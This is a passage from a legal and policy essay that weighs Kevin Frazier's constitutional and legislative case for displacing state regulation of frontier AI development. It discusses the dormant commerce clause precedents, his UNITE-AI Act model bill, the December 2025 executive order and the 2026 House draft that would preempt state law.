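*Buck* is itself a dormant commerce clause case, so the pork decision might limit the obstruction doctrine too. Frazier raises this objection and answers it by comparison with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with the freedom to buy and sell labor. The Court later abandoned the whole doctrine behind *Lochner*, so its reasoning could not be revived now under a new name. By contrast, Frazier says, the pork case only raised doubts about whether judges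 can weigh a state's moral preferences against economic costs, and it left the principles of market access and uniformity intact. He also says his doctrine draws on other parts of the Constitution, including the Privileges and Immunities Clause and the guarantee clause, which promises every state a republican form of government.

Frazier is right that the Court did not overrule *Buck*, *Southern Pacific* or *Kassel*. But his summary of the pork case omits that all nine justices rejected a near-automatic ban on extraterritorial laws, and his complaint about SB 1047 depends on the bill's extraterritorial reach. The other clauses don't help his argument much either. He concedes that the guarantee clause argument has appeared mostly in law reviews and that the Privileges and Immunities Clause is far from reliable.

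According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices left open how courts should treat state laws that impose conflicting requirements on companies elsewhere, which gives him a better opening. Knoll and Mason (2022), in *National Pork Is a Bibb Case, Not a Pike Case*, cite *Southern Pacific*, *Bibb* and *Kassel* as cases in which the dormant commerce clause already limits how far state rules may diverge. A company subject to two incompatible AI laws could rely on those cases without any new doctrine. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, however, Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh doubt that a separate test for inconsistent state rules survived the pork case, and they would use ordinary Pike balancing.

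Frazier also says his test would be more precise and durable than balancing tests, whose results shift with the makeup of the bench. But in his own leading cases, the Court considered the strength of the state's interest. In *Cottrell*, Brennan faulted the lower court for giving too little weight to the national interest and too much to Mississippi's. In *Southern Pacific*, the Court found that the national interest in efficient railways outweighed Arizona's interest in its train limits. The *Kassel* passage that Frazier quotes depends on a finding that Iowa's safety interest was "illusory". A judge who followed these cases would still have to ask how much good a state's AI law does, and Frazier's paper doesn't weigh the safety benefits of either AI law.

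### Trucks, trains and AI models

The pork opinion treats transport as a special case. Goldsmith and Volokh quote its statements that the modern precedents on the instrumentalities of interstate transportation concern "trucks, trains, and the like" and that pigs are neither. According to Legal Planet's *Taming the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023), the majority mostly confined the *Pike* balancing test to interstate transportation and to laws whose uneven effects reveal an intent to discriminate. That reading may be too narrow, since Goldsmith and Volokh find a majority of justices, across the separate opinions, who would not limit *Pike* to those two groups. Still, *Buck*, *Southern Pacific*, *Kassel* and *Raymond* are all about transport, so it matters whether an AI model is more like a train or its cargo.

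Goldsmith and Volokh liken online content to cargo and distinguish it from the internet's physical infrastructure and protocols. A data center or a fiber-optic cable would seem to belong with the infrastructure. Frazier thinks it would be a mistake to read the old cases as only about transport. In his view, roads and rails represented the networks that the federal government had built or deliberately left open. He lists the internet, the power grid and the physical infrastructure of the digital economy as their modern equivalents, but not frontier models.

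The transport cases are a poor fit for laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because for now a frontier model looks more like a product that companies sell over the network than the network itself. Arizona's limit slowed trains that were only passing through on their way to other states, while New York's law does not affect a request that someone in Ohio sends to a model in California. There are still some reasons to add these cases. If Frazier is right that a lab can train only one model for the whole country, the lab can't swap models at a state line, much as a trucker can't easily swap mudguards there. Many businesses also build products on these models, much as shippers depend on a railroad.

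### Finding a federal initiative without a statute

The federal initiatives test would give judges the most freedom. In *Buck*, Congress had expressed its purpose in statutes that paid for highways. Where a statute like that exists, a company can usually argue preemption, so Frazier's test matters mainly where there is none. Frazier writes that decades of sustained investment "speak for themselves", and he counts "intentional abstentions" as part of the federal effort. A judge would have to distinguish a deliberate federal choice to leave AI alone from a failure to pass a bill, and the two can look the same. Federal policy on AI can also change with each president, while the test depends on a policy steady enough for states to obstruct.

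The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under Frazier's test, a judge could erase a state law based on a federal policy that Congress never put into law. Frazier uses the test against New York's Climate Change Superfund Act but does not apply it to either of his AI examples. He objects to the act, which would make fossil fuel companies pay $75 billion, because he thinks it disrupts an energy policy that the federal government has pursued partly by choosing not to regulate.

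*Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933) is a difficult case for Frazier's test. Ohio refused to let a trucking business use the state route from Cleveland toward Flint, Michigan, because of congestion, and the Supreme Court allowed the refusal. Frazier calls this a likely misstep because the roads had received so much federal money and Ohio had little evidence, drawn from a report on just 2.5 miles of highway. But Brandeis wrote both this opinion and *Buck*, eight years apart. He apparently saw no contradiction between stopping a state from limiting competition and letting it limit traffic for safety, even on roads that mattered to interstate commerce. This suggests a much narrower reading of *Buck* than Frazier's, which matters because most state AI laws are at least presented as safety laws.

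### Frazier's own reservations

Frazier writes that each test rests on a handful of cases and that the doctrine needs far more of them. He leaves it to others to write a fuller account based on the constitutional text and its original meaning, and accepts that their work might complicate the doctrine or reorder its tests. Some decisions do not fit any of the three tests, which he thinks may mean there are more tests to find. In a companion post, he says that a few cases "under a pithy title" are not enough to justify changing the law of federalism.

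Frazier is bolder in the paper's conclusion, where he says the three tests are already sufficient to resolve the most pressing constitutional questions about state AI laws, and that courts can use them without a fully mapped framework. This is hard to reconcile with his call for much more evidence. He compares the obstruction doctrine to the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great importance, and which also emerged slowly before it won wide recognition. But the Supreme Court itself adopted the name "major questions doctrine". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published reply to Frazier's paper, and no brief or ruling that cites his doctrine.

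## Federal control of AI development, state control of AI use

Besides relying on the courts, Frazier has asked Congress since May 2025 to take charge of AI development by statute. A valid federal law would displace state rules however courts interpret the dormant commerce clause, so this is the surer route to what he wants, provided that Congress acts.

### From the moratorium to a model bill

In their May 2025 Lawfare article, Frazier and Thierer gave Congress two options. It could expressly preempt contradictory state rules by setting a uniform national standard. If that proved too hard, it could pass a "learning period moratorium", a temporary stop to new AI rules while lawmakers studied what needed regulating. They wanted few exceptions, mainly for policing and education, where state bodies use algorithms themselves. They were wary even of local bans on pricing software, because the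 effects might spread nationwide. Federal rules for frontier models, such as minimum transparency standards, could come later.

On 22 May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. States could still have applied laws that treated AI like any other technology. In their June explainer, Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could instead strengthen its rules for all automated lending decisions. This advice was risky because the bill's moratorium also covered "automated decision systems".

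Senators shortened the ban to five years and tied it to new broadband money, as Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin probably overstates the opposition to preemption in general. Charlie Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats still wanted some form of it. But after the vote, more politicians opposed eliminating state AI laws without replacing them.

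In September 2025 Frazier published a model bill, the UNITE-AI Act, in Lawfare as a draft for discussion. It is much narrower than the moratorium and gives states far more room to regulate than he and Thierer proposed in May.

### How the UNITE-AI Act would work

The bill defines "AI innovation" as designing, training or distributing AI systems for general availability, including decisions about when and how to release a model. It defines "AI use" as applying a system to a particular activity within a state, such as hiring or policing. Fine-tuning a model for a specific local purpose does not count as innovation unless it mainly determines what people in other states get. A state can't avoid the bill by describing a training rule as a rule on use.

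The proposal would stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws on AI innovation that affect interstate commerce. A savings clause would protect their laws on AI use, and Frazier gives the examples of banning certain police uses and requiring labels on deepfakes in political ads. General laws, such as product liability laws, would also survive. In unclear cases, a court would consider whether the law mainly addresses a local matter, whether it requires changes to a model's design or training, and how its effects on other states compare with its local benefits. That comparison is very close to Pike balancing, which Frazier's later Cato paper criticizes as imprecise.

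A state that still wanted to regulate development could ask for a waiver from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It would have to identify a distinct local problem, show that it had considered alternatives, and certify that the law would not in practice force anyone outside the state to comply. NIST would take public comments and normally decide within 90 days after the comment period closed. The state law would have to expire within 18 months unless the legislature renewed it with a new waiver. Frazier thinks a major advance in AI models takes roughly that long. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a waiver early if the law was seriously harming the national interest.

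People and companies based outside the state could challenge its law in federal court in that state, in their home district or in Washington, DC. If they won, they would get an injunction and their legal fees but no damages. Frazier offers this as a practical answer to the problem of consent, since people cannot vote out another state's legislators.

All waivers would expire at the end of the three-year period, and the displaced state laws would not automatically return. A commission including state and industry representatives would advise Congress on what to do next.

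### A school rule, a safety test and a companion chatbot

Frazier gives a school district's rule on when teachers may use AI as an example of a local matter. The rule affects teachers and pupils in the district and gives no developer a reason to change a model. Even if the district bought a model fine-tuned for its curriculum, the bill would normally treat that as tailoring for a local purpose, and the rule would stand without a waiver.

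If a state required developers to test every frontier model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, it would need a waiver, because the bill lists safety testing requirements among the laws it would displace. The state would have trouble showing that the problem is distinctively local, and it could hardly certify that labs elsewhere would be unaffected. A second state that wanted the same requirement would also have to explain why it was not duplicating the first. The waiver process therefore works worst for the most serious dangers, because they are rarely confined to one state.

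Disclosure laws like SB 53 are harder to classify. They govern developers but do not require changes to a model's design or training, and a court would look for such a requirement, among other things. Frazier's other writing suggests he would want these laws displaced. In FEE's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), he and Antoine Langrée, a student of law and transatlantic affairs, put SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws most open to challenge, because they regulate labs before deployment and their benefit to residents is "diffuse at best".

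A law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a state required companies to stop their chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors. The law would protect local children, a traditional state concern. A company might comply by using age checks and filters only in that state, in which case the law looks like a rule on use.

But suppose the filters miss too much, and the only reliable fix is to retrain the model. The savings clause does not protect laws that "effectively regulate AI innovation itself", and the bill allows only minimal effects on a model's design. The state could reply that a company can fine-tune a separate local version. If the company changed its model for everyone because that was cheaper, a court would have to decide whether the state or the company had caused the effects outside the state.

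The law would probably survive if it set a result and let companies choose how to reach it, but probably not if it prescribed how to train the model. For a law between those two, validity could depend on how good filters are at the time, so the same statute might be valid one year and preempted the next. Frazier presumably does not want that, since he has listed child safety among the subjects that belong to the states.

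### What states and companies could do instead

Frazier bases state authority on the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. He and Langrée illustrate its limits with quarantines, which apply to people in a particular place and directly reduce a danger to the community there. On this view, Illinois can regulate AI in job interviews, but a rule on training models exceeds the police power.

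In his House testimony, Frazier advised states to begin with measures unlikely to interfere with AI tools, such as training for users, AI literacy programs and standards for what state agencies buy. When states do regulate, he wants sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, and independent evaluations. He thinks most state "experiments" are not really experiments, because legislatures rarely collect data or repeal laws that fail. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Congress and to state laws on AI use.

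He also argues that companies, especially startups, may be better laboratories than states. In The Regulatory Review he suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can offer a product under flexible standards if it shares information with the regulator. Utah already does something like this, and he and Thierer praised it in May.

Frazier concedes that private governance tends to work only in competitive markets. This is a serious limit for frontier models, which are so expensive to train that few companies can make them. A sandbox also needs rules that the regulator can relax. If no government had binding rules on frontier development, a lab would have little reason to accept the sandbox's duty to share information.

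### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The order's core provision created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Frazier defended the order in an op-ed, *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach*. He compared AI to a car, for which states may set speed limits and license drivers as long as they leave the engine's design alone. He rejected the charge that the task force could "neuter" valid state laws, because the order gave the Attorney General no new authority and only set priorities.

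He is right about that, which also means that the order can do little. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no general federal statute on frontier models. Frazier wrote that the order gives a "clear answer" that Congress should write the national rules, but the order can't make Congress write them. He acknowledged much of this the next day in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025), where he said that the task force's success remained to be seen and that Congress had to take the lead regardless.

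Reason (2025) reported that a draft leaked in November would also have put pressure on states by having the Commerce Department withhold broadband funds from those whose laws clashed with the president's AI plan. Losing money does not invalidate a state's law, but it might persuade the state to repeal it. Frazier's op-ed defends only the lawsuits, not the withholding of funds.

The history of car emissions rules also complicates Frazier's engine comparison, because a state regulated engine emissions before Congress did and helped bring about the federal rule. California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), their history of preemption for the Carnegie Endowment. Carmakers asked for national standards once other states began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress agreed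 to override state rules but let California seek a waiver.

### Who is in charge if Congress does nothing

The main objection to Frazier's position is that it could remove state law and leave nobody in charge. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, raised it against the moratorium in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025). They pointed out that twenty states had laws on election deepfakes, which the moratorium would have blocked without replacing them. They overstated the effect on privacy when they claimed that it would undo all state privacy legislation, since general privacy laws would mostly have survived. The UNITE-AI Act preserves state laws on AI use, which addresses their point about deepfakes, but the objection still applies to frontier models.

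The legal scholar David Rubenstein argues more broadly in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. He has also argued that federalism is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure", as quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI*. This means that if an industry wins over one government, or one government stops working, others can still act.

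Frazier replies, as he also told the House subcommittee, that Congress's silence does not give states permission to regulate AI development. He and Thierer add that the framers gave Congress the lead on commerce even if this delayed substantive rules. On this view, the Constitution may allow the country to go without a rule for a while.

As a legal argument, this reply assumes what Frazier needs to prove. States do not need permission from Congress to protect their residents. When Congress is silent, a state law stands unless the Constitution forbids it, so the reply works only if one of his other constitutional arguments succeeds. It is better as a reminder that a gap in federal law does not expand a state's powers.

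The gap is harder to accept given his own warning to the subcommittee about AI-enabled biological weapons, where he called the response "a national endeavor" that state laws must not hinder. His bill would block state safety tests for three years without creating a federal one, which is a long time to go without a binding rule if the danger is as urgent as he says. The bill also expressly denies NIST any independent power to regulate AI innovation, beyond handling waivers and coordination.

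Frazier could answer in two ways. He could say that better AI also strengthens defenses, so slowing it down carries its own security risks. He makes this argument in the essay that introduces the bill, though his examples there are deepfakes and cyberattacks rather than pathogens. He could also say that federal agencies already have some powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model over its cyber capabilities, as Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something*. But Bullock uses the episode to argue for legislation, because officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI. Neither answer is a reason for Congress to remove state protections before it has written its own.

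### Replacing state rules before removing them

Bullock, Fu and Phillips-Robins accept much of Frazier's division of labor between federal and state governments. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for Carnegie, think the case for federal regulation is strongest in model development, a national industry that requires expertise states mostly lack. Bullock also thinks that, ideally, the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier development. All three disagree with Frazier about timing.

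Congress usually sets a federal rule when it preempts state law, according to the Carnegie history. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress overrode the law within weeks of its taking effect but substituted a weaker federal labeling rule. The Carnegie history also found little sign, as of September 2025, of the conflict between state AI laws that preemption is meant to fix. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, but these are similar enough that this finding is still mostly true.

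Frazier and Thierer cite counterexamples, including the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which banned certain state taxes on internet access and online commerce without replacing them. Bullock agrees that removing rules can be good policy, but he replies that Congress made a deliberate choice about a narrow, well-understood subject. Airline deregulation in 1978, another of Frazier and Thierer's examples, stopped states from regulating fares and routes but left them free to regulate airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

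Bullock would therefore match each preemption clause to a federal policy. For example, if Congress adopted transparency duties for frontier developers, it could displace state transparency laws and leave other state laws in place. He thinks even three years may be too long for AI and prefers two. His approach seems a better way to handle uncertainty than Frazier's bill, because it lets states reveal problems that Congress has not anticipated. But it also carries a risk that Frazier warned about in *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025), which is that labs may adapt to state laws in ways that permanently change the direction of AI.

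Commentators also disagree about whether Congress may preempt state law without replacing it. The Carnegie piece argues that the Supreme Court requires a federal scheme that regulates private companies or people. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog argues that a bare moratorium would be a bad idea but within Congress's power.

### The 2026 House draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Like Frazier's bill, it would displace state laws on model development for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The main difference is that it would also regulate the developers.

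| | UNITE-AI Act | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws governing AI innovation that affect interstate commerce | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model |
| Fine-tuning | Usually exempt if done for a specific local purpose | Part of development |
| Federal duties for frontier developers | None | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, report incidents, undergo outside audits |
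| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Stays in NIST, handles waivers and advises states | Leaves NIST, oversees audits and transparency, with $100 million a year |

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to judge a state law by what it does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court has already refused to let California get around a federal ban on state slaughterhouse rules by regulating meat sales instead. Under that approach, the draft would displace parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, if companies could realistically comply only by training or fine-tuning their models. Frazier's exemption for local fine-tuning would give the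 Idaho law a somewhat better chance of surviving.

Even so, the House draft better answers the objection that nobody would be in charge, because developers would have federal duties while the states stood aside. Its mandatory audits go further than the minimum transparency standards Frazier and Thierer suggested in May 2025.

The sponsors released the text as a discussion draft to invite comments. In July Bullock reported that Trahan's office might strengthen the draft's audit rules and whistleblower protections, and he hoped the sponsors would also narrow the preemption.

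Congress has not passed the draft. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, September 2026) reported that lawmakers were unlikely to act on AI's larger risks before the midterm elections. According to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), members of the new Congress want stronger regulation, but their bills could face a veto.
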